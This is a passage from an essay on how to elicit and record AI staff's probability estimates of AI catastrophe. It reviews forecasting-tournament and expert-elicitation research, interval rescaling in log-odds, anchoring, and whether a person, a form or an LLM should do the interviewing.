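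Other sports research suggests that thinking in detail can make predictions worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* reports that Kwanho Suk and colleagues at Korea University analysed 1.9 billion bets and ran laboratory studies. People who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting which side would win than people who bet only on the result. An interviewer who asks for a detailed story of how AI causes a disaster before asking for its probability may get a less accurate estimate than one who asks for the probability first.

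*Going with your Gut* (Singleton, Reade and Brown, 2019) found that players in a football score forecasting game tended to make their forecasts worse when they revised them before the match. This seems to conflict with *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which found that the most accurate forecasters of world events updated their beliefs often. The difference is probably that a geopolitical question can stay open for months, and good forecasters change their numbers when something happens. Someone who revises an estimate forty minutes into an interview has usually received no news. The revision may still be an improvement if the interviewer's questions brought to mind evidence that the respondent had neglected.

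### What forecasting tournaments add

The closest evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. The team assigned volunteers to training at random and every question had an outcome, so it could tell whether training made people more accurate.

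*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6–11% over four years. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability and what happened. The training covered several topics, including how often similar events had happened before, how far to move an estimate on new evidence and which biases to watch for, so it's hard to tell which part improved accuracy. Mellers et al. (2014) found that training and working in teams each improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

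Trainers taught these habits before people forecast, while an interviewer usually asks for reasons afterwards. But tournament forecasters also wrote rationales for their forecasts, and *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to look for features of these rationales associated with accuracy.

Two features stood out: the use of a comparison class and dialectical complexity. A comparison class is a set of similar past cases. When forecasters were asked in 2019 whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer, one used a comparison class by noting that the last such launch was in 2017, while another speculated about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention. Dialectical complexity measures how far the writer grapples with conflicting considerations, so a rationale that often uses "however"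 scores highly. A rationale that keeps adding reasons for the same side, linked by "moreover", scores highly on a different measure, elaborative complexity.

In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters, accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with dialectical complexity, 0.18 with comparison classes, 0.12 with the number of words and 0.11 with elaborative complexity. Koriat and colleagues similarly found that supporting reasons added little and conflicting ones went with better judgement. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the correlation for comparison classes was higher, at 0.32. Of two forecasters picked at random from that project, the one whose rationales used more comparison classes would be more accurate about 60% of the time. That's useful over many forecasts, but a poor basis for trusting one engineer's estimate over another's. The correlations also use each person's average over at least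 ten rationales, and an interview may yield only one or two.

A correlation doesn't show that making someone write a better rationale will make them a better forecaster. In the fourth year, the project randomly varied what people thought they would be judged on. Some expected to be judged only on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, and others on both reasoning and accuracy. The table gives the results for trained forecasters who wrote enough rationales to analyse. Accuracy is in standard deviations above the average forecaster.

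| Trained forecasters, year 4 | Words per rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 46 | 0.01 |
| Alone, judged partly on reasoning | 58 | 0.09 |
| Alone, judged only on reasoning | 62 | 0.00 |
| In teams | 54 | 0.21 |
| In teams, judged partly on reasoning | 68 | 0.22 |
| In teams, judged only on reasoning | 73 | 0.18 |

People who expected judges to look only at their reasoning wrote about a third more and forecast no better. Over all four years, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this kind of accountability added 21 words and 0.04 to accuracy, while teamwork added only nine words and 0.18. Accountability also increased the use of comparison classes about as much as training and teamwork did, after allowing for length. So people can learn to write like good forecasters without forecasting like them. (These groups include only people who wrote at least ten usable rationales,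 so they aren't the full groups that the organisers assigned at random.)

This should make an interviewer wary of telling staff what a good answer contains. A respondent who knows that analysts will look for comparison classes can easily mention one, even if they didn't use it to reach their estimate.

### Forecasting with a language model's help

A language model can help a forecaster by supplying facts and estimates, or by asking questions that make the forecaster use what they already know. An LLM interviewer should only ask such questions. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the main experiment on the subject, tested whether supplying facts and estimates helps.

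Each of 991 participants answered six forecasting questions and could consult a chatbot throughout. The first group's chatbot had instructions to follow the habits of the best human forecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. The second group's chatbot had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Both chatbots would give a forecast if asked. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People in the first two groups were 24–28% more accurate than the control group. When one question with extreme answers was left out, the improvement was 41% for the first group and 29% for the second.

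The bad chatbot helped surprisingly much, perhaps because people gained mainly from a strong model's knowledge and from having a number to start with, and less from its advice on how to reason. But the control group had both a weaker model and no forecasts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's knowledge from that of the starting number. No group had a chatbot that only asked questions, so the 24–28% figure shouldn't be quoted as evidence for AI interviewing. A researcher could test what the questions contribute by giving two groups the same model and forbidding it to state any fact or number in one of them.

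An LLM interviewer that offered forecasts would also defeat its purpose, because a researcher who wants to know what Anthropic's engineers believe learns little from 60 estimates that Claude has nudged towards its own. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that their chatbots worsened the group's combined forecast by making people's answers more alike, but they were trying to improve forecasts rather than measure beliefs.

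### The Ohio State experiment

Even an interviewer that only asks questions can change people's answers. In December 2024, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. One group only chose an answer on a seven-point scale. A second chose an answer and then typed a reply to a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" A third chose an answer and then discussed it with an AI interviewer, which was told to ask at most three follow-up questions. A fourth talked to the AI before choosing an answer, and a fifth only talked to it. Near the end of the survey, everyone answered the two scale questions, most of them for the second time.

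The AI interviewer did get people to give more reasons. They wrote more than twice as many words as people who got the fixed question, and gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

It also led some of them to change their answers. On immigration, the share of people who gave a different answer the second time was 13 percentage points higher after an AI interview than among people who had only chosen an answer, and six points higher after the fixed "why" question. On tariffs, the increases were eight points and three. The changes tended to be towards the ends of the scale. Compared with people who had given no reasons, those who spoke to the AI moved outwards by an average of 0.064 scale points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. The immigration figure is equivalent to about one person in 16 moving a single step outwards and nobody else moving.

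Austin and colleagues describe this as polarisation, which is accurate but makes a small effect sound large. The AI also may not have caused it. The fixed question moved people outwards by 0.057 points on immigration, nearly as much as the AI did, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The simplest explanation is that giving reasons for an answer makes a few people surer of it, whether they are responding to the AI or to a fixed question.

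Bad interviewing probably can't explain much of the change. The AI interviewer broke its instructions in about half of the interviews, but nearly always by asking two questions at once. It pushed back against people's opinions in at most about 5% of interviews, too few to account for most of the 13-point increase in changed answers on immigration.

The group that talked to the AI before choosing an answer was more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay than the other groups, by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale, but its views on tariffs were no different. Because these people hadn't given an answer before the interview, nobody can tell whose views it changed. The order also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had chosen an answer first, and protecting jobs if they had talked to the AI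 first.

### Distortion or reflection

A person who changes an answer after explaining it may have improved it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes people form after thinking about their reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, but argue that such changes can have bad consequences. On immigration policy, nobody can tell whether the new answer is better, because no outcome shows which answer was right.

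Near-term forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Suppose that in interviews with AI company staff, 100 estimates start at 20% and fall to 10% after the probes. Scored by squared error, the revised estimates were better if fewer than 15 of the 100 events happen, and the original estimates were better if more than 15 do. For any pair of estimates scored this way, the dividing line is the midpoint between them. A move towards 0% or 100% is therefore not a fault in itself, but it is a distortion if events turn out to be less predictable than the revised estimates imply.

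Telling the two apart takes many forecasts. Even if 100 events are unrelated and each has exactly a 15% chance, the number that happen will typically differ from 15 by three or four, so counts of 12 and 18 would both be unsurprising. The researcher also needs a comparison group that gives each estimate twice without probes in between, because some people will change their number anyway.

Findings from near-term questions may not apply to estimates of extinction. An engineer asked whether a model will pass a test by March can draw on dozens of earlier tests. If probes help by reminding people of such cases, they may do little to improve estimates of an event with no precedent.

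### The probes this evidence supports

The interviewer should ask for a number as soon as the respondent understands the question, before any discussion of reasons, and ask again after the probes. Without the first number, nobody can tell whether the interview changed the estimate. Some people may defend a number because they have already stated it, so it's worth asking a few respondents for a number only after the probes, as a check.

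The interviewer can then ask for the respondent's own reasons, followed by a contrary one. Asking for a contrary reason is harder here than in a quiz like Koriat's, where volunteers had chosen one of two answers. A contrary reason could only lower their confidence, which helped because they were overconfident. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 5% could be wrong in either direction. If the interviewer asks everyone with a low estimate why a catastrophe might happen, and everyone with a high estimate why it might not, the estimates will tend to move towards the middle whether or not they were too extreme. A more neutral probe is "What's the best reason to think your number is wrong, and would it make the number higher or lower?" The interviewer can then ask for the best reason in the other direction. If the respondent only doubts something they have already said, the interviewer should ask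 for a separate reason.

The interviewer next asks for a comparison class: "What past cases would you compare this with, and how did they turn out?" Suppose an engineer gives a 70% chance that a model will pass a test by the end of the quarter, then recalls that only three of the last ten models met a similar deadline. The engineer may lower the estimate or explain why this model is different. For human extinction, respondents may reasonably choose very different classes, such as earlier dangerous technologies or species wiped out by a more capable species, or say that there is no good comparison. The interviewer shouldn't suggest a class before the respondent gives the second number.

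Asking people whether they considered similar cases isn't useful. In the tournaments, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class, but their answers correlated at only 0.29 with the software's measure of comparison-class use in their rationales, which predicted accuracy much better. Telling respondents to think hard or to beware of overconfidence probably won't help much either. Koriat and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings and encouragement to work harder didn't reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew the outcome all along. Having people explain how the opposite outcome could have happened did reduce it.

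In the last probe, the interviewer asks what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. This works best when the interviewer names a particular result, such as a deception test that finds no deception. Its main value is that others can later check whether the evidence appeared and whether the person changed their estimate. There's little reason to expect it to improve the estimate given in the interview.

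When the second number differs from the first, the interviewer should ask why. A respondent who says "I'd forgotten about misuse" has reconsidered the risk. One who says "I thought you meant extinction" has answered two different questions, and the analyst should discard the first number. Someone who says 30% sounded silly once they heard themselves defend it may be reflecting or embarrassed, so the analyst should keep both numbers.

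## Recording a probability and a range

After probing, the interviewer still has to record an estimate. If an engineer at an AI company has said "maybe 4%, but I really don't know", that answer can't yet be compared with a colleague's. The interviewer also has to decide whether to question it, and survey researchers and specialists in expert elicitation give nearly opposite advice about this.

### Staying neutral or pushing back

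Survey interviewers try to treat everyone alike, so that differences between answers come from the respondents. Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione set out the usual rules in 1990: read each question exactly as written, probe without suggesting an answer, record what the person says without interpreting it, and show no opinion of it. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2%, and the chance of extinction at 5%. These estimates are inconsistent, because extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity, but a strictly neutral interviewer would record both without pointing this out.

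If an interviewee rated human extinction as more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, a facilitator would point out that extinction includes that outcome and so can't be more likely. Facilitators also train the experts they interview. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, a facilitator met each expert in person, explained probability and uncertainty, worked through an example question, and warned them about the main biases before starting. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which covers the European Food Safety Authority's methods, lists basic training in probability among the minimum requirements.

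Whether to challenge a respondent's estimate depends on what the number is for. A regulator who wants the best available estimate of a risk needs slips in arithmetic corrected. But if a researcher wants to know what staff believe, a facilitator who talks a worried engineer down from 20% to 8% spoils the measurement. An interview can serve both purposes if the interviewer takes the first number neutrally and challenges the respondent only before asking for the second. Even then, it's best to challenge only inconsistencies, not opinions. The interviewer can fairly ask "You said 2% and 5%. Can both be right?" but not "Isn't 5% rather high?"

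Explaining what a question means compromises an interviewer's neutrality less than it may seem to. In a 1997 experiment, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad found that people answered questions about complicated cases far more accurately when interviewers were allowed to explain the terms.

### SRI, SHELF and IDEA

Of these three protocols, SRI's is the closest to a staff interview, because it is designed for one expert and one interviewer. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) described it in 1975. It has five stages:

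- Motivating: the interviewer explains what the number is for and looks for reasons the expert might shade it, such as fear that an employer will see it.
- Structuring: they define the event so precisely that someone who could see the future would know whether it had happened.
- Conditioning: the expert goes through the evidence, so that the answer doesn't depend on whatever came to mind first.
- Encoding: the expert gives numbers, often with the help of a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector of adjustable size. The expert chooses between betting on the event and betting that a spinning pointer will stop in the sector. The interviewer adjusts the sector until the expert has no preference.
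- Verifying: the interviewer checks that the expert stands by the result, for example by describing bets that follow from it.

The probability wheel works badly for small risks because a 1% sector is only 3.6 degrees wide. An imaginary bag of 1,000 balls, some of them red, is easier to use.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, is for groups of experts. Each expert first judges an uncertain quantity privately. The facilitator then shows everyone's judgements, and the experts discuss why they differ. Next, they agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed judgements and tells the group what it implies, so that they can correct it.

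*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research a question and answer it alone, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them with a facilitator's help, and then answer again in private. The analyst averages the second answers. Unlike SHELF, IDEA doesn't require the experts to agree. The discussion is meant to share evidence and reveal where experts have interpreted the question differently.

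In Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates. Discussion improved the estimates further and helped people catch mistakes. One person had answered 60 to the starfish question, apparently while thinking of coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

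ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* lists five common protocols, including SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Interviewers can use much of what these protocols recommend in one-to-one interviews.

| Step | Protocol | In a one-to-one interview |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the purpose and discuss motives | SRI | Keep |
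| Define the event | All | Keep, using the tested wording |
| Train the expert with a practice question | All | Keep, in about five minutes |
| Ask for extremes before a best guess | SRI, IDEA | Keep |
| Describe what an answer implies | SRI, SHELF | Keep, after the first number |
| Show and discuss other people's answers | SHELF, IDEA | Drop, or do in writing weeks later |
| Agree on a group answer | SHELF | Drop |
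| Average the answers | IDEA | The analyst can do this afterwards |

Guidance on elicitation differs on when to give experts evidence. EFSA requires giving them the relevant evidence well before they start. Hemming and Burgman's guide recommends waiting until after the first round, so that experts use their own reasoning and don't fix on a number in the briefing. An interviewer who wants to know what staff already believe should also wait.

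There is little reason to defer to any protocol on small points of procedure, since *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost every choice of method lacked empirical support.

### The four questions

People's ranges are usually too narrow. Haran, in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, cites research in which ranges that people were 90% sure of contained the right answer only about half the time. The four-step question, which IDEA uses for most quantities, is an attempt to reduce this overconfidence. For a risk, it might go like this:

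1. Realistically, what is the lowest the probability could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the truth?

The word "realistically" discourages people from giving a range of 0% to 100%, which would be safe but useless. The extremes come first so that people consider evidence on both sides before giving a best guess. In later experiments, however, people's best guesses were about as accurate when they gave them first, which casts doubt on the value of this order. The fourth answer starts at 50% because anyone less confident than that is saying the truth probably lies outside their own range, and few people mean that.

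Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the method on 79 specialists, who predicted rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine animals. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than in earlier research. The study also compared the method with a version in which the researcher set the confidence level. Letting experts choose their own level did better by 0.61 standard deviations, although the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than one standard deviation.

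### Rescaling the range

Because respondents choose their own confidence levels, their ranges aren't directly comparable. A range of 1–10% means something different from a person who is 60% confident in it than from one who is 95% confident. Hemming and Walshe's reef study stretched or shrank every range to a common level of 80%:

lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 / confidence

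upper bound = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 / confidence

Suppose the engineer gives a best guess of 4% and a range of 1% to 10%, with 60% confidence. Converting this to an 80% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, or 4/3. The lower bound becomes 4 − 3 × 4/3 = 0%, and the upper bound becomes 4 + 6 × 4/3 = 12%.

The zero is wrong because the engineer has just said that 1% is the lowest realistic figure, and 0% would mean that a catastrophe is impossible. The reef study cut ranges off at zero when they went below it. That is reasonable for a count of starfish, because a reef may have none, but it doesn't help with a probability that nobody believes could be zero.

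Rescaling in log-odds avoids this problem. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no lower limit as p approaches zero. The engineer's three numbers become −4.60 for 1%, −3.18 for 4% and −2.20 for 10%. The distances from the best guess are 1.42 and 0.98, and stretching them by a third gives 1.89 and 1.31. The new bounds are −5.07 and −1.87, which convert back to about 0.6% and 13%.

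| Rescaled to | Linear | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% confidence | 0% to 12% | 0.6% to 13% |
| 90% confidence | −0.5% to 13% | 0.5% to 15% |

Log-odds suit small probabilities because a fall from 1% to 0.1% is a large change, and log-odds treat it as one. But this rule is also only a convention, and it doesn't work when a respondent answers 0% or 100%. It's safer not to stretch ranges far beyond the confidence level people stated. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow and their 50% ranges too wide, while their 70% ranges were about right.

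The interviewer should show the engineer the result and ask, "At 80% confidence, this would make your range about 0.6% to 13%. Does that look right?" In the reef study, participants saw their rescaled ranges and could change them in the second round. The analyst should still keep the four original answers, since somebody may later prefer another rescaling rule.

### What a range around one event can mean

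The fourth question makes sense for an estimate of the number of starfish, because researchers can count them and check whether the count falls inside the range. A catastrophe by 2050 will either happen or not, and neither outcome is a value between 1% and 10%. So it's unclear what "truth" the engineer is 60% confident about.

This is why IDEA normally drops the fourth question for single events and asks only for a lowest, highest and best guess. Hemming and Burgman's guide says the aim was to spare experts from giving a probability of a probability. Without the fourth question, the lowest and highest guesses mainly help people think about their best guess, and there is no confidence level to rescale.

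In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI nevertheless ask all four questions about probabilities. Their examples concern steps in a cyberattack. Criminals attempt such steps many times, so an expert can be right or wrong about the success rate. That makes the questions easier to defend here than for human extinction, which has no such rate.

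The range can still be meaningful if the interviewer explains what it represents. One good version of the fourth question is "Suppose you spent a month studying this, with access to every company's internal results. How likely is it that your number would end up between 1% and 10%?" For example, the engineer might think the risk is 1% if monitoring works on future models and 10% if it doesn't, with a two-thirds chance that it works. The engineer's overall probability is then 4% (2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 10%), and the range shows how far that estimate would move if the engineer learned whether monitoring works.

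The same example shows that "best guess" is ambiguous. The engineer thinks a month of study would most likely lead to a figure of 1%, but would bet on 4% today. A second SaferAI paper on cyber risk notes that experts tend to report the most likely value. An interviewer who wants the overall probability should therefore ask, "Is that the figure you find most likely, or the one you'd bet on now, allowing for everything you're unsure of?"

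A wide range does not make a catastrophe more likely. A colleague who says 4% with a range of 3–5% should accept the same bet on the event as the engineer, and a journalist who reported that the engineer puts the risk at "up to 10%" would mislead readers. The engineer does expect to learn more than the colleague. New evidence about monitoring should barely change the colleague's number, but it could more than double the engineer's.

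### What two AI risk studies asked of their experts

SaferAI used IDEA in two studies of AI-assisted cybercrime in 2025. In the pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. They made five estimates, each assuming the model could solve a harder task from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The organisers told them the chance was 25% without a model.

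The organisers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two couldn't attend, two left halfway through and two misread the question, so only five gave a full set of usable answers. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read and make an estimate with a short rationale, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates moved apart. For the fourth task, the three people in one group began at 40–60% and ended at 55–60%. The two in the other began at 32% and 35%, and both ended at 33%. The first group thought a model this capable would make up for criminals' lack of skill, while the second thought real malware development was much messier than solving exercises. Anyone who had run only one of these groups would have seen close agreement, without knowing that a similar group had reached a very different answer.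 One-to-one interviews avoid this convergence, but they also prevent experts from correcting one another.

The larger study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached. The experts estimated ten factors in a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into a network, at each of five levels of AI ability. For each of these 50 estimates, they gave a best guess, a lowest value, a highest value and a confidence level, along with a rationale. Each person therefore gave 200 numbers in a single round. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) led an online discussion. The process took weeks or months of part-time work.

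Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues also checked whether people gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgment. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. For some experts, then, the width of a range was a poor guide to how unusual their view was. Nobody knows the right answers, so readers can't tell from the correlation who was overconfident.

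Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for attacks without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. An interviewer sitting with them could have asked about both within seconds. Experts seem to notice wrong numbers. Murray and colleagues report in their methodology paper that they secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That was only one reviewer, but it's a good reason to read answers back to experts.

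Hemming and Burgman's guide recommends at most 15–20 questions in a full day of face-to-face elicitation, or about three an hour. An interview with AI company staff that also explores their reasons probably has time for only two or three risks, so the researcher should choose them carefully.

### "50%", round numbers and anchors

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks people for their chance of living to a certain age. In some rounds, interviewers followed up answers of 50% by asking whether living and dying were about equally likely or whether the person was just unsure. Most said they were unsure.

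When a risk is small, counting "50%" as an estimate when it means "don't know" can distort the average a lot. Suppose 50 staff give estimates that average 6%, and another ten say 50% because they don't know. The average for all 60 is 13%, more than twice as high, although the ten have expressed no view. The interviewer should ask everyone who says 50%, "Do you mean that it's as likely to happen as not, or that you can't put a number on it?" Someone who can't give a number may still be able to say whether the event is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of 100. If not, the interviewer should record "don't know". Staff at AI companies may also say "10%" when they don't know, so the interviewer should check what they mean by that too.

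Rounding distorts estimates most when they are near zero. Rounding 0.2% to 1% multiplies the estimate by five, while rounding 43% to 40% changes it very little. After any answer of 1% or less, the interviewer can ask whether the person means closer to one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for AI risks with little or no historical data. Bands reflect how vague these beliefs are, but they are hard to combine. If a disaster requires three steps, and the probability of each falls in a band from 10% to 100%, the probability of the disaster could be anything from 0.1% to 100%. It's better to record a number, with a range to show how vague the belief is.

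Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard, even an irrelevant one. In the pilot study, four of the seven first estimates for the easiest task were within three points of the 25% baseline. That might be sensible, since an easy task provides little evidence of a model's ability, or it might be anchoring. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimates because each task was harder than the last. An interviewer should never mention a probability before the respondent does, not even a colleague's estimate or a survey figure, and should vary the order of the questions between respondents.

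Another way to reduce anchoring is to ask for comparisons instead of estimates. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people made a series of choices on a computer, which worked out a range consistent with those choices. In four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that asked for values directly. An interviewer could do something similar by asking whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing a red ball, then changing the number of red balls and asking again. Half the respondents should start with many red balls and half with few, because the starting point can itself be an anchor.

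### When the parts contradict the whole

Suppose an engineer gives a 10% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, whether through misuse, an accident or loss of control. The interviewer then splits loss of control into steps and asks how likely each one is, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Engineer's answer |
|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI that could cause such a catastrophe | 60% |
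| That AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend | 30% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 40% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 | 50% |

Multiplying the four answers gives a 3.6% probability for loss of control (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). This is consistent with the 10% only if misuse and accidents contribute at least 6.4%, which would make them nearly twice as likely a cause as loss of control. The interviewer can point this out and ask whether the engineer believes it.

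If the engineer replies that loss of control is almost the whole problem, at least one number has to change. Raising the chance that safeguards fail won't be enough, because even certain failure would bring the total to only 9%. The engineer has to raise the probability of another step as well, or lower the 10%. The interviewer should leave this choice to the engineer.

Splitting a risk into steps creates errors too, so the more detailed answer isn't necessarily better. People may forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened, and give too low a chance that safeguards fail against an AI that is already capable and badly motivated. They also tend to leave out routes to disaster that they can't describe, which Murray and colleagues recognise as a drawback of detailed models. And a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, seven steps at 60% each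 multiply to less than 3%. The interviewer should therefore ask about the overall risk first, split it into only a few steps, and ask a follow-up question if the two estimates don't match.

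## Choosing who asks: a person, a form or a language model

The main options for questioning AI company staff are a colleague, an outside researcher, a form that respondents fill in alone and an LLM interviewer, and each can change the answers. Suppose an engineer estimates the overall risk of disaster at 10%. A web form can multiply their probabilities for each step towards disaster and show that the result doesn't match, but it is harder to find out why with a form. A person could usually find out in a minute, but the engineer might not have told a person 10%.

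### How the asker can move an answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that look good to whoever receives them. Its direction is hard to predict for AI risk. An engineer might give a risk estimate of 10% to a colleague on the safety team, who would find 1% complacent, but 1% to a manager who is about to release a model. Respondents can also change their answers out of deference, adopting the view of someone who seems to know more.

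Staff members' fear of exposure depends more on who might find out what they said than on who asks. A form can be more frightening than a trusted colleague because it leaves a written record.

| Asker | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Understands the work and notices gaps in an argument | The respondent protects a working relationship and skips what "everyone knows" |
| Outside researcher | Has no power over the respondent's career | May miss the weak point in a technical argument |
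| Form | Uses the same words for everyone, with nobody to impress | Can't notice a misreading |
| LLM interviewer | Can follow up any answer at any hour | May agree, suggest arguments or steer everyone the same way |

Human interviewers also differ. One who finds an estimate of 40% shocking may question it for ten minutes but let an estimate of 2% pass without comment. If each interviewer conducts m interviews, and a share ρ of the variation in answers comes from differences between interviewers, the variance of the average answer grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If three interviewers each question 20 staff and ρ is 5%, the factor is 1.95, so the average from these 60 interviews is only about as precise as one from 31 interviews without such differences.

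Using one LLM for all 60 interviews may conceal this problem rather than solve it. If the LLM's manner adds three percentage points to everyone's estimate, the answers won't vary any more than usual, so the shift won't be visible in the results.

### Interviews and forms in expert elicitation

Most of the evidence on interviewing experts compared with sending them a form comes from forecasts about energy. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the costs of five technologies in 2030, including nuclear and solar power. Each expert gave a best case (the 10th percentile), a median and a worst case (the 90th percentile). The researchers measured the width of the range relative to the median:

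width = (worst case − best case) / median

Ranges from face-to-face interviews were 33% wider than those from online or postal forms, after adjusting for the technology, the expert's background and the assumed research funding. The extra width came from lower best cases, as worst cases were no higher. For an expert with a median of 10 cents, a range of 6–14 cents on a form would become roughly 3.4–14 cents in an interview.

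Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so wider ones are probably an improvement, but nobody could check them against costs in 2030. The elicitations also didn't assign experts to interviews or forms at random, and Nemet and colleagues acknowledge that experts who agree to a long interview may already take a broader view of what could happen. Only one end of the range moved, apparently because the interviews made experts think more about breakthroughs than about obstacles. An interview about AI risk could also extend a range in only one direction, depending on which possibilities the interviewer encourages people to imagine.

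*Facing the experts* (Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, 2014) compared interviews with a web survey as ways to elicit estimates of how much energy power plants would use to capture their carbon dioxide in 2025. Fifteen experts took part in interviews of two to eight hours, and 12 completed the web survey. For the three most mature technologies, the interviewed experts did not give wider ranges than the web respondents. Their median estimates of energy use were about four percentage points higher, but nationality could explain the difference, since nearly all of them were American and nearly all the web respondents were European.

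The interviews were better at revealing answers the researchers hadn't planned for. Some experts thought certain technologies would never work, and the original questions didn't allow for that view, so the interviewers added a question about it. When the researchers later contacted the web respondents, only one gave a chance that a technology would fail completely. Another implied that his figures expressed a general opinion of the policies and weren't really estimates of energy use. Without the follow-up, the researchers would have treated his figures as forecasts.

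The best causal evidence comes from a randomized experiment. In *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*, Baker, Cruickshank and colleagues (2019) used students as experts on student life and asked them 20 questions, such as how long someone would wait for the library elevator at a particular time.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 39 | 34 |
| Median time taken | 90 minutes | 36 minutes |
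| Average width of range, relative to median | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Truth outside the student's 90% range | 55% | 51% |

Neither method came close to eliminating overconfidence, since the truth should have fallen outside only 10% of the ranges. Overall accuracy was also about the same.

The last two rows cover only seven of the 20 questions, because the researchers couldn't fairly compare the rest. On eight of those, the true answer lay outside the scale the online form first showed. Students could extend the scale, but the initial range still anchored their answers and made them less accurate. The researchers discovered this only because they later learned the true answers. They worry that an analyst might have accepted the faulty answers as genuine if the truth had stayed unknown, as it does for extinction estimates.

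I therefore don't expect an interview to give wider ranges or more accurate numbers than a good form. The main reason to interview AI company staff is to catch misread questions and answers that the form has no place for. If researchers use a form, it should have an empty box for the probability, because a slider or a preset scale suggests an answer.

### What people disclose to a machine

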